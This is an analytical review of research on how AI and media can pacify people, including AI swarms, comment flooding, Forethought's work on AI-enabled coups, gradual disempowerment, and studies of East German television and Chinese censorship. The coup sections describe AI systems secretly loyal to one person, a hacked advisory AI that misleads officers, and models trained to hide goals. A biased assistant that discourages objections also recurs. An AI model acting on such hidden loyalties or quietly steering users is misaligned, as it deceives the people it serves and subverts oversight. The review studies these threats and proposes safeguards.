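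A different argument concerns tools built to persuade particular people. A 2020 version, written when GPT-3 was new, describes several kinds. Analysers identify which messages work, as political campaigns already do by testing two versions on different audiences. Feeders control what people see. Chatbots talk to the target directly, while coaches read the target's messages and advise a human persuader. The more speculative tools are drugs that make people suggestible and inputs that make an AI system change sides. An attacker could find such inputs by experimenting on a stolen copy of the system, whereas a person can't be copied.

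These tools could become powerful before general AI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, for several reasons. Weak versions of most of them already exist, and a system doesn't need human-level ability in everything to persuade someone of one thing. Human persuaders have few chances to practise on any given type of person, but a system with records of millions of conversations can learn which approach works on whom. Language models can also measure a person's ideology easily, and developers can use those measurements to train a persuasive system. Software can learn from each day's conversations, whereas earlier propagandists waited a long time for noisy feedback.

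The same 2020 version predicts gradual change, because defences will improve too, and gives only a 5% chance that the problem is more important than AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The main concern is that society's ability to reason could decline modestly at a time when society has to notice and solve problems with AI. One of the paper's forecasts, that chatbots might become good before general AI arrives, has since come true.

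Someone who wants people to stay passive doesn't have to change their views, so even a modestly persuasive tool might be enough. Suppose the six willing analysts have thresholds of 0 to 5, and someone asks each of them separately to leave the filing to a colleague. If each has a 20% chance of agreeing, the chance that all six still file is $0.8^6$, or about 26%. A tool that makes the request 30% more likely to succeed raises each analyst's chance of agreeing to 26%, and the chance that all six file falls to $0.74^6$, or about 16%. But the same tool would work just as well for a colleague who wanted all six to file.

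### Making a subject embarrassing

People can also avoid an idea because of who else holds it. *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, calls the deliberate use of this tendency a "clown attack". The attacker makes sure that the people seen discussing an idea are ones the target looks down on, so that the target avoids the subject for fear of losing status.

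The post suggests, for example, that people take the Snowden revelations about mass surveillance less seriously when right-wing cranks bring them up. It makes a similar claim about the hypothesis that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. A social media company could produce this effect by choosing whose posts on a topic to show. It could also let an algorithm try many combinations of posts on many users and keep the ones that steer users best. The feed could be accurate 98% of the time, so that users would trust it enough for the other 2% to influence them.

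The proposed victims are AI safety researchers, who are among the people best placed to resist a dangerous AI project. Such an attack, if it worked, would pacify them efficiently. They would never consider the idea long enough to form an opinion, so the attacker would not have to change their minds. The attack would raise the threshold for speaking out by making it more embarrassing to speak first.

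The post expresses more than 90% confidence that the human brain is highly vulnerable to such attacks, and more than 70% that they are common and that governments or intelligence agencies use them deliberately. Some sensitivity to status is easy to accept, since most people have at some point kept quiet about an idea to avoid being associated with others who hold it. But the claims about actual use need separate evidence, because people could be vulnerable to these attacks even if nobody carried them out.

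The post gives no direct evidence of covert use, such as a leaked plan, a former employee's testimony or data on what a platform showed to whom. It argues from motive and capability, and sometimes calls its claims "mathematically provable" without giving a proof. Its examples also have an ordinary explanation, since cranks are drawn to secrets and cover-ups without anyone prompting them.

The post concedes that real clowns are so common that an attack is very hard to detect. It treats this as a reason for attackers to use the method, but it is also a reason not to infer an attack from the presence of clowns. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that an agency is discrediting some topic, and that cranks will take up the topic with a probability of 90% if the agency is at work and 80% if it isn't. Seeing cranks discuss the topic then raises the chance of an attack only to about 11%. To reach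 70%, you would need evidence that is much more common when there is an attack than when there isn't.

AI safety researchers are also an odd target. According to the post, many people still regard smarter-than-human AI as science fiction, so those who chose to work on it had already accepted some ridicule. They may care more about their standing among colleagues than about public opinion, in which case an attacker would need people inside the field who make it look ridiculous.

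Defenders of the post can reasonably reply that the lack of evidence counts only weakly against a covert operation, since a competent one would leave little trace, and that security engineers fix a serious flaw without waiting to catch someone using it. They could also point out that some organisations do profile political targets. *Puppets or partners?* describes leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese firm whose "Smart Propaganda System" collects millions of data points a day and builds psychological profiles. Researchers link it to campaigns against Hong Kong's 2020 protest movement and around Taiwan's 2024 election.

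The reply justifies taking precautions, especially easy ones such as judging an idea separately from the people who promote it. It doesn't justify the 70%, since GoLaxy's documents show an interest in manipulating political opponents but not the use of this technique. And anyone can blame a hidden enemy when any idea is discredited. Platform data could help settle the question. If a company showed users low-status advocates of a topic far more often than the advocates' share of posts and popularity would predict, that would be useful evidence.

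### Invented crowds

Fake crowds are easier to document than clown attacks. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of groups of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities and memories. The accounts work towards a shared goal while varying what they say, adjust to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. Older networks of automated accounts were easier to detect because they tended to repeat themselves.

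A swarm could make a minority view look like the majority's by spreading it through many communities at once, and people would then adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think. It could also stop people from acting even if their opinions stay the same. Suppose that 30 of the 100 people in an online group are protesting, and that another member will join them if at least a quarter of the group is protesting. She would join, since 30% already are. But if an attacker adds 200 fake members who seem content, the protesters make up only 10% of the group, and she stays out.

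Harassment is the more direct way to make people passive. Schroeder and colleagues describe thousands of AI personas abusing a journalist, whistleblower, academic or dissident, and adapting to each response. The target may have withdrawn from public life before the platform's staff work out that the critics aren't real. Unlike most methods in this literature, harassment targets pivotal people and doesn't require them to believe anything false. A journalist may withdraw even if she knows that every message came from a machine.

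Swarms might also target voters. Software could run thousands of small experiments an hour to learn who intends to vote and what puts them off, though an operator could use the same method to increase turnout. In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, someone made a cruder attempt to reduce turnout, using automated calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged voters to "save their vote" for November. The calls discouraged voting without promoting a different candidate. An estimated 25,000 people received them, but this figure doesn't show how many stayed home as a result.

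The last danger is that people who suspect machines write much of what they read online may retreat to private groups or stop taking part. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some attackers would welcome exposure, because news of the manipulation also spreads distrust. Anyone can then accuse a real opponent of being a bot.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and they report evidence against them. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that human operators could not work fast or cheaply enough, and that AI removes those limits. This is plausible for the amount and quality of the content, but it is less clear that cheaper content would reach the other 99% of users unless the AI accounts can also gain acceptance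 in communities that the Russian accounts never entered. Platforms also have a commercial reason to intervene before users leave, though they might aim only to keep the problem tolerable.

### More letters than anyone can read

People can also stop taking part in politics because the office that receives their letters can no longer cope. In *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that this could happen even if every AI model behaves as it should.

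Writing to an agency has always taken some effort, which kept the number of letters low enough for its staff to read. AI removes most of that effort. One person can now generate thousands of distinct, plausible comments on a proposed rule, and agencies often have a legal duty to process them. Each person who wants attention then has a reason to send more, which slows the process for everybody. Agencies may respond with complicated forms, paid fast lanes or rules that let them ignore whole classes of submissions. They can also use AI to sort the comments, but then the sorting system determines whose comments get attention.

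People can overwhelm government offices with requests even without AI. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local election offices with requests for records, and Maricopa County, Arizona, had to reassign staff from running elections to finding documents.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues are mainly concerned with what this does to institutions, but it also changes people's incentives to write. Suppose the town with the unfair fee receives so many fake letters that the council reads only one letter in a hundred. The average value of a genuine letter to the residents then falls from $100 to $1, which is less than the $5 worth of effort it takes to write. A resident who used to write out of public spirit could reasonably stop, even though no one has tried to dissuade her. If AI also cuts her effort to 50 cents, the letter is worth writing again, but everyone else has the same reason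 to write, so the council receives even more letters.

This may well happen unintentionally, but someone who wanted to close a public consultation could also flood it on purpose. The twelve analysts would be safer than the public, because an internal procedure that accepts objections only from named staff is hard to flood with fake ones. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend a similar safeguard for public channels, where people could prove that a submission comes from a real person without giving up their privacy.

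One objection to arguments from epistemic security is that societies will adapt to AI, as they did to the printing press and the internet. Some proponents reply that AI is advancing too quickly for institutions to adjust without help.

### Cheaper speech for everyone

AI makes it easier for ordinary people to speak and organise too. Schroeder and colleagues accept that openly disclosed tools could help people who lack time or fluency in a language to take part in politics. *Puppets or partners?*, which shares six authors with the paper on swarms, develops this case further. Its best argument is that AI could make it less dangerous to speak out first. A lone dissident is easy to punish, but if a coordination app releases thousands of messages at the same moment, the state may be unable to punish all the senders.

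Conditional pledges are a strong answer to the threshold models, in which a gap in people's thresholds can stop a crowd from growing because people join one after another. Suppose instead that all 100 people in Granovetter's square privately tell an app how many others would have to join them, and the app signals everyone once it has enough pledges for all of them to act together. Everybody's threshold is 99 or lower, so everybody acts despite the gap. To prevent this, an attacker would have to make somebody unwilling to act even in a full crowd, or break people's trust in the app.

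*Puppets or partners?* concludes that current commercial designs fail all four of its conditions for a tool to empower its users. Poorly funded groups must be able to use the tool on roughly equal terms with rich ones; users must be able to see who is behind an instruction and who pays for it; they must be able to change the text substantially; and the operator must be accountable. Governments can also use these tools to stage displays of loyalty that drown out the opposition.

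But these conditions apply to apps that direct a campaign from the centre, not to an ordinary chatbot that someone asks to explain a bill or draft an objection. Such a chatbot makes objecting easier, provided that it doesn't talk the user out of it and somebody reads the result. It does little about the other reasons people stay silent. An analyst who fears for her job is no safer if AI helps her write an objection in ten minutes, and she would gain more from five colleagues who file objections at the same time.

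## Arguments from the concentration of power

Even dictators need other people to fight, administer and work for them, and those people can refuse. Soldiers can decline to fire on a crowd, and an analyst can hold up a licence by refusing to sign it. Such refusals limit a ruler only while the work depends on the people refusing. Several writers argue that advanced AI could remove this limit by doing the work instead, in which case it would matter much less whether people were willing to resist.

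### The people a ruler needs

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few were in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too.

People who seize power also need the rest of society to cooperate if they are to keep it. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one. Elected leaders who dismantle checks on their own power, as happened in Venezuela, also depend on cooperation, so they have to give their supporters a plausible justification for each step.

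Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could remove the need for this cooperation.

- A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems for the whole executive branch that put his directives first and do little to check whether they are legal. Some officials resign in protest, but he goes ahead anyway. Their resignations may even help him, since he no longer has to dismiss them.
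- AI systems could be loyal to somebody in secret. The head of an AI company could tell an obedient AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. That generation could do the same to its successors, until an army buys one of them.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons.

All of this requires AI that outperforms the best human experts at such tasks, and AI was far from that level when the report came out. Researchers had already trained models to hide a goal until they could act on it, but Forethought considered this deception basic and easy to detect at the time.

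### Coups that depend on silence

Davidson's account of how coups succeed comes from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. According to Singh, soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and to be on the winning side, so the plotters' main task is to make everyone expect the coup to succeed. They seize a radio station and announce that they have won, and the claim becomes more believable when nobody contradicts it. They may also gather the senior commanders and declare that everyone in the room has agreed. Each commander who says nothing makes the others more likely to believe it.

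Davidson told AXRP that a tenth of an army could take power even if most of the other soldiers opposed the coup, provided that those opposed didn't know how many others agreed with them. Like the citizens in Kuran's theory of revolution, they would each be hiding a view that most of the other soldiers shared.

AI could make this kind of silence easier to produce. Forethought imagines a military in which most personnel take strategic advice from the same AI system, because it is better than its competitors. A few officers planning a coup hack the system and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The other officers don't have to approve of the coup, as long as they do nothing to stop it.

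This would be deliberate pacification of pivotal people through a tool they trusted. The scenario is invented, though, and the tactic would fail if enough officers phoned one another before believing the system. It works best where people have one source of information, which is also when propaganda helps the regime in Edmond's model.

Machines could be passive in the same way. Davidson suggests that plotters could succeed with only 10% of a robot army if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Military robots that did nothing by default would help the plotters in that case, even though the default may sound safe.

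### Whether automation makes pacification unnecessary

If AI can replace the people who might refuse orders, a ruler may have little reason to pacify them. Forethought expects that a ruler who took power in a coup with such AI could also replace striking workers and, eventually, the allies who helped with the coup. On this view, an agency that could replace its analysts with AI wouldn't need an assistant that talks them out of objecting.

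This conclusion assumes that automation goes very far. AI would have to do the fighting and the physical work as well as the paperwork, and it would have to obey reliably. Any laws requiring a human signature would have to be gone. The conclusion also assumes that people who no longer have any work to withhold can't obstruct anything, though they can still block roads, for example.

One can also draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that pacification is most useful shortly before AI has fully replaced the staff. Suppose that the regulator needs eight of its twelve analysts to process a licence, and all twelve want to refuse. As AI takes over the work, the regulator employs fewer analysts and needs fewer of them to cooperate.

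| Stage | Analysts employed | Analysts needed | Refusals that stop the licence | Analysts a pacifier must discourage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 12 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| AI does half the work | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| One analyst checks and signs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full automation | 0 | 0 | None can | 0 |

As the staff shrinks, someone using AI to make people passive has fewer analysts to discourage, and each remaining analyst matters more, until the last one can stop the licence by herself. The stakes may also be highest at this point, because insiders who object before the handover might prevent it but might have no way to reverse it afterwards. At an AI company, these insiders might be engineers who could notice someone training a secret loyalty into a model. In an army, they might be officials who could refuse to buy robots that obey one person.

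This argument holds only if the insiders know what they are helping to build, and a plotter who relies on secret loyalties would try to keep them from finding out. The transition also has to be slow enough for an objection to matter, and discouraging people has to be easier than dismissing, paying or overruling them. In another of Forethought's scenarios, some engineers want ethical limits on the AI system that will replace senior engineers, and management defeats them simply by arguing that the limits would harm productivity. The agency could also keep the analysts who were least likely to object.

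Forethought draws neither conclusion about pacification, and both could be true at different times. If so, anyone using AI to pacify people would need to discourage only a small number of them for a limited period, which is easier than keeping a whole population passive indefinitely.

### Losing influence without a plot

People could also lose their leverage without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these systems can't run without human work. In the United States, for example, about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for more than a century. If AI does most of the work instead, a government or a company has less reason to care what people want.

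When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it in others too. A company that replaces its workers may earn more money, which it can spend on lobbying and on changing public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Favourable laws and attitudes then make it easier to replace more workers. A state that taxes AI companies instead of wages depends less on its citizens, much as some oil-rich states do now. It may also use AI to influence what people believe, which makes it harder for them to organise against these changes.

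Some remedies move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies to support people without jobs, those people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If it regulates AI's influence on culture, it gains more control over what citizens read and hear.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would coordinate to stop this, even if they saw it coming. A company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that gives up the benefits of AI may fall behind its rivals. This is harder to solve than the free-rider problem in Olson's theory, because a company that holds back on its own may go bankrupt, while a resident who writes a letter about an unfair fee loses only a little effort.

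Most of these effects are not pacification, because nobody intends them. The main exception is that states might use AI to predict unrest and stop it early, which would be intentional but may involve force.

How worried to be depends largely on whether AI will replace nearly all human labour or make people more productive. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, complains that many economists consider only the second possibility. The paper's argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show whether people are losing influence or how quickly. Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics that could help track this, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

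### Richer but less powerful

A smaller share of the economy need not make people worse off. If people receive 60% of an economy worth $100, and AI then makes it grow to $2,000 while their share falls to 6%, their income doubles from $60 to $120. The podcast host Rob Wiblin puts a version of this objection to Duvenaud, pointing out that if people own all the AI systems, the profits will go to them.

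Duvenaud accepts that life might be very comfortable for a long time. But he doubts that people would keep their property once they no longer understood or ran the economy that produced their income. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the wealth that industrialization created. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. Later, land or energy could become scarce, and people might be unable to outbid AI systems for what they need to live.

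The historical examples also partly support the objection. As Duvenaud understands it, the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms, and a figurehead king can live very well. He told Wiblin that he has no decisive argument against people keeping a small share forever, and he calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the story. His reply therefore shows that people would be vulnerable, but not that they would become poor.

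Prosperity could still make people less likely to resist. If life improves as they lose influence, they have less reason to complain during the years when complaining might work.

### Failing to notice in time

Hadshar also expects that rising wealth could weaken resistance, because many of today's elite would profit from AI. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she describes the erosion of public understanding as one of three routes to an extreme concentration of power, alongside deliberate power grabs and economic dominance.

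Public understanding could erode if events moved so quickly that people could follow them only through AI filters, which might be biased. It could also erode if powerful people used AI to hide what they were doing. Companies and governments are unlikely to volunteer information about their most capable systems or their private deals. Citizens might then be unable to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent shift in power, and they would also have wars, unemployment and other urgent problems to think about.

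Hadshar imagines a United States that still holds elections. Political parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by technology companies. The candidates compete to offer voters the most generous handouts, and voters are happy because they are getting richer. A small group decides on foreign policy and investment. People keep the right to vote in this scenario, but they stop using politics to contest the decisions that matter most.

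One objection is that concentrating power would take it away from almost everyone, including many people who are powerful today, so they would have good reason to unite against it. Hadshar answers that they might not notice in time, or might be too distracted or comfortable to act. Qureshi also asks why people would trust what AI systems told them about the powerful. Hadshar agrees that very untrustworthy systems might be less dangerous, because people would stop using them. She worries more about systems that are biased but still too useful to give up.

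Hadshar thinks journalists and courts may be more important checks than the public as a whole, so she asks where they will get their information in 10 or 20 years. If a biased AI assistant steered a few investigative reporters away from a story, millions of people might never learn that there was anything to resist.

But this is a forecast about much more capable AI. Hadshar told Qureshi that she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving at its current level. She also thinks AI tools might help the majority coordinate faster than ever, which would make power harder to concentrate.

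### Citizens with time to protest

Duvenaud expects that governments would still have a reason to suppress political activity after AI had taken people's jobs. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he attributes much of Western citizens' good treatment to their usefulness, saying that "life can only get so bad when you're needed."

If people lived on a basic income from the state, their main way to get more money would be to press the government for it, and many might become full-time activists. Duvenaud told Wiblin that states can tolerate civil disobedience today because most people have jobs and can't spend every day blocking roads. If 30% or 40% of people had nothing else to do, he thinks the state would have to crack down or collapse. The state would also have less reason to protect people's freedom, since it would no longer need them to work.

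A government that doesn't need people's cooperation may still need them not to interfere, which is a good reason to doubt that automation would make pacification unnecessary. But Duvenaud is guessing how people without jobs would behave. He also imagines them enjoying luxury apartments while the machine economy grows, and people that comfortable might not protest much. If they did, a rich government could pay them more instead of restricting their freedom.

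Wiblin's summary of the interview adds that governments are unlikely to let citizens have AI capable of organising a coup or an effective protest, and would keep the most capable models for themselves. Withholding such AI to prevent protest would count as pacification. Chatbots that refuse to help people organise could have a similar effect without a government order.

Planning a coup and organising a protest both involve recruiting people, choosing a time and keeping plans from the authorities. A government could therefore have a legitimate reason to restrict an AI system that plans coups, and the restriction could also stop the system from helping with a peaceful occupation of a public square. People have organised protests without AI for centuries, so how much this matters depends on how much organisers come to rely on it.

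### Keeping the ability to refuse

Wide access to AI would make it harder for one group to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Forethought recommends that developers share systems that are good at political strategy with the public where possible. Where that would be too dangerous, it recommends sharing them with groups such as company employees, auditors, journalists and representatives of all political parties. Hadshar likewise wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists, not only the executive, to have the best AI. She admits that a tool that helps citizens coordinate could also help people planning a coup.

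AI systems could also do some of the refusing that people do now. Forethought wants developers to train them to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties in AI systems or get around a company's security. It also wants the systems to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. Such rules may be hard to write, because the law can be unclear in a constitutional crisis and some steps towards a coup look like ordinary lobbying. Developers would therefore also need to log how people use the systems and review patterns over many sessions.

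A more tentative proposal is to ban fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers could then respond to a domestic uprising, so a government would still need people who could refuse its orders. Another is to divide control of military AI among several officers and buy the systems from several providers. That would also make it harder to give every officer the same false advice.

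Forethought would also forbid developers from instructing a model to influence people in ways they don't know about, and would let everyone read the rules for the models they use. If somebody had told the regulator's assistant to discourage objections, that instruction would be forbidden even if all the assistant's figures were accurate, and the analysts could look for it in the assistant's rules. Forethought also recommends legal protection for whistleblowers, and says that employees of AI companies should keep their influence over development even after AI could replace them.

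Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, human oversight of critical decisions, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. But they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Limits on AI would also work poorly if only some countries adopted them, since the others could become more powerful.

Some safeguards may just give the advantage to a different group. Hadshar told Qureshi that audits for secret loyalties could prevent a company from staging a coup, but they could also stop a well-meaning company from adding a hidden means of disabling systems that a government was abusing. Government oversight of AI companies has the reverse problem.

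A determined leader could remove many of these protections. Forethought still expects the protections to prevent some coups, because many people might seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. It wants the protections in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup, while companies and governments still depend on people who can insist on them.

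## Historical evidence on distraction, contentment and targeted discouragement

Hadshar's prediction that comfortable voters would stop contesting important decisions is about the future, but governments have had comfortable, distracted and discouraged citizens before. Archives and leaked files often show that a government tried to make people passive. Showing that the attempt worked is harder, because that requires comparing the people the government targeted with similar people it left alone.

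### Western television in East Germany

By the 1980s, 85% to 90% of East Germans regularly watched West German television. Many scholars assumed that this weakened the communist regime by showing viewers open political debate and a higher standard of living. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) tested this assumption with survey data that the East German authorities had kept secret.

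Terrain and distance cut most of the Dresden district off from Western signals. A state research institute surveyed 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, between November 1988 and February 1989. In the Dresden district, 64% of respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2% in the other seven districts.

Comparing viewers directly with non-viewers would be misleading, since people who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch. Kern and Hainmueller compare places instead. In its simplest form, their estimate is

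$$\text{effect of watching} = \frac{\text{difference in regime support between the areas}}{\text{difference in the share of people who watch}}$$

Suppose that support is 0.13 points higher outside Dresden on a four-point scale, and that the share of people who watch television is 62 percentage points higher there. If television is the only relevant difference between the two areas, watching it raises support by 0.13/0.62, or about 0.21 points.

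After adjusting for differences such as age and parents' occupations, Kern and Hainmueller estimate that watching raised support by 0.19 to 0.26 points, depending on the question. They had expected it to lower support. Viewers felt more attached to East Germany and were more likely to agree with how its leaders used their power.

Entertainment is the most likely explanation. East Germany had few restaurants, cinemas and clubs, and Western programmes made evenings at home more enjoyable. Watching them raised people's satisfaction with their leisure options by about 0.40 points on a five-point scale. News of crime and unemployment in the West may also have put viewers off capitalism, but the evidence for this is weaker.

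People with Western television also seem to have been less eager to leave East Germany. Those who applied for an exit visa risked losing their jobs. Within the Dresden district, counties without Western television had an average of 6.03 new applications a year per 1,000 residents between 1985 and 1988, compared with 2.82 in counties with at least partial reception. In the town of Weissenberg, where residents had illegally put up a satellite dish, local officials reported that everyone who had applied to leave had withdrawn their application. But the officials were asking to keep the dish, so they had a reason to exaggerate.

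The main weakness is that the comparison relies heavily on one district, Dresden. If people there were unhappier for some other reason, the difference would be mistaken for an effect of television. Kern and Hainmueller found no sign of this in data on housing, pollution, health care or the 1946 elections. They found similar effects in a 1984 survey, and when they replaced the Dresden group with 167 people from Greifswald, a northern town that also had poor reception. The visa figures for the whole country fit this explanation less well, because East Berlin had Western television and still had the second-highest application rate of the eight districts.

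This passivity was unintended at first. West German broadcasters weren't trying to help the East German government, whose youth squads tore down hundreds of aerials in 1961. But by 1988 East German leaders had read reports that viewers were more content, and they lifted nearly all restrictions on private satellite dishes. A government can therefore take advantage of a product that keeps people content even if it didn't build the product.

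### Content people and the protests of 1989

The regime collapsed less than a year after the survey. If television had kept people from protesting, protests should have been more common in counties that couldn't receive it. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern (2015) looked for this difference in *A spatial analysis of the impact of West German television*, although they mainly wanted to know whether Western news had instead helped protests spread.

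Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015) describes a study that used police and secret-police records to map 2,734 protest events between September 1989 and March 1990. The study estimated the strength of the Western signal in each county and adjusted for more than 20 social and economic differences. Counties without West German television were no more likely to have protests than counties with it. The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) had already reported Kern's argument that Western television did not spread the protests.

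Television made young people more content and probably made some of them less likely to emigrate, but it had no detectable effect on protest. Two effects may have cancelled out, with entertainment keeping some viewers at home while news of the marches drew others out. Or the effect may have been too small to matter. A slight rise in the average viewer's contentment might not have changed the mind of anyone willing to march first, and people who would march only once others had would then have joined in whatever they had been watching.

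*Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action* reports a similar result for the East German uprising of June 1953. A stronger signal from RIAS, an American-run radio station in West Berlin, did not make places more likely to join the revolt, although historians have credited the station with spreading it. Social ties probably mattered more. If so, someone who controls only what people watch and hear will not control the conversations in which they decide to act.

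### Better products and weaker users

People can also be satisfied with a service while losing the ability to change how it works. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, compare the histories of four technologies that promised to act for their users: ad blockers, spam filters, recommender systems and robo-advisors (programs that manage people's investments).

Spam filtering is their clearest case. In the 1990s, volunteers compiled lists of computers that sent unwanted email, and anyone running a mail server could use the lists. People argued in public about who belonged on them and how to get removed. Spammers then took over large networks of home computers, and the lists couldn't keep up. Big email providers responded by training filters on their customers' mail, and outsiders could not inspect those filters. The industry's main forum for setting standards admits only members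 and keeps its proceedings private. Much less spam reached inboxes, but people outside the big providers lost most of their ability to contest what counts as spam.

In ad blocking, by contrast, volunteers maintained public lists of advertisers to block, and anyone who disagreed with a decision could copy a list and change it. Google later limited what ad-blocking extensions could do in its Chrome browser, citing security and speed. The lists survived, and the blocker uBlock Origin still uses them in full on the rival browser Firefox, where it stops far more advertising than Chrome's built-in filter does. This suggests that users don't have to give up control to get a product that works well.

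Gamba and colleagues conclude from these cases that people can contest a technology's rules together only if they can see enough to judge how it behaves, have somewhere to run an alternative that the company doesn't control, and have a formal way to challenge decisions. Users of recommender systems never had any of these three things, so they had no organised power to lose.

Most of this isn't pacification, because it didn't require anyone to want passive users. Gamba and colleagues also chose the four cases themselves and describe each one's history without measuring how organised the users were. They leave open whether spam filters could have improved as much under public control. But the cases show that satisfaction is a poor measure of political agency. If the regulator had surveyed its twelve analysts in the month they stopped filing objections, they might have rated the assistant highly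 for saving them time.

The same pattern may be starting with AI agents, which do tasks such as shopping or booking for their users. Many of them connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024 and later gave to an industry foundation. Anyone can propose a change to the standard, but companies in the top membership tier hold the seats on the foundation's governing board, and user groups have no formal standing. Gamba and colleagues think these arrangements are still new enough to change.

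### News that people don't look for

East Germans watched Western television mostly for entertainment, though it also carried serious political news. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2019), Chen and Yang tested whether people in China would do the same if they could get around internet censorship.

Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing and set aside the 331 who already used tools to bypass the censors. They randomly chose two-thirds of the rest to receive such a tool free for 18 months. For four months, they also encouraged some students to read foreign news, first with newsletters about blocked websites and then with four quizzes. Each quiz paid $2.50 for correct answers, which students could find on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

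Only 53% of the students who received the tool without encouragement activated it, even after six reminders. By comparison, 86% of the students who won a free subscription to a video service activated it within a week. Students who actively used the tool spent much of their time on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and fewer than 5% of them regularly read foreign news.

The newsletters alone made little difference, but the quizzes did. Students who had received both the tool and the encouragement read the *New York Times* for 5.6 minutes a week while the quizzes ran. Over the next 14 months, without further payments, they read it for 4.4 minutes a week more than students who had received only the tool. This suggests that most students had ignored foreign news because they underestimated its value, rather than because they were afraid or uninterested in politics.

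Reading it changed their views. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that these students trusted the government 21.3% less than students without access did. They were also 64% more likely to plan on graduate study abroad. Western television, by contrast, seems to have made East Germans less likely to leave. The difference makes sense if the East Germans watched mainly for entertainment while the students were reading political news.

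This is strong evidence that a government can keep many people uninformed without making information impossible to get. It is weaker evidence about political action. The students said they were more willing to act to bring about change, but Chen and Yang measured intentions and self-reported behaviour, not attendance at protests. About a quarter of the students had also left the study by the final survey, though at similar rates in each group.

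The information didn't spread much between students either. If a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Chen and Yang calculate that this spread is too weak to inform the whole student population unless many more students start reading foreign news.

In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts describes how a government can exploit this low demand through "friction", making information slow, inconvenient or slightly expensive to get. Determined people will still find it, but most will do something else, and they may blame a bad connection instead of the government. She distinguishes friction from fear, which relies on threats, and from flooding, which buries information under other material.

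Friction works best when people hardly notice it. According to earlier research cited by Chen and Yang, when China suddenly blocked Instagram in 2014, many users got tools to bypass the block, and some then visited Twitter for the first time. In Chen and Yang's own experiment, students who noticed that the censors had blocked *The Economist* spent more time reading it. Similarly, an assistant that refused to explain how to file an objection might make an analyst more determined to file one, whereas an assistant that explained the procedure but made it sound tedious might not.

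### What China's censors remove

Friction discourages people from looking for information. Censors can also remove information, and the posts they remove show what worries them most. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) built a system that downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared.

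They looked mainly at sudden bursts of discussion and classified each burst by whether the event behind it had collective-action potential. An event had this potential if it involved protest or crowds forming offline, concerned people who had organised protests before, or stirred nationalist feelings that had led to protest in the past. The classification didn't depend on what an individual post said, so posts praising the government and posts attacking it could fall into the same category.

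King and colleagues compared the share of posts that censors removed during each burst with the share they removed on the same topic at other times. On average, the share was 27 percentage points higher during bursts about events with collective-action potential, but almost unchanged during bursts about government policy and other news. When the police arrested the artist Ai Weiwei in April 2011, for example, posts about him increased and so did censorship, as Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* describes. Censors also removed posts about a rush to buy salt after the Fukushima nuclear accident, when people had heard that iodised salt would protect them from radiation. The rumour had little to do with criticising the state, but it was bringing crowds into the shops.

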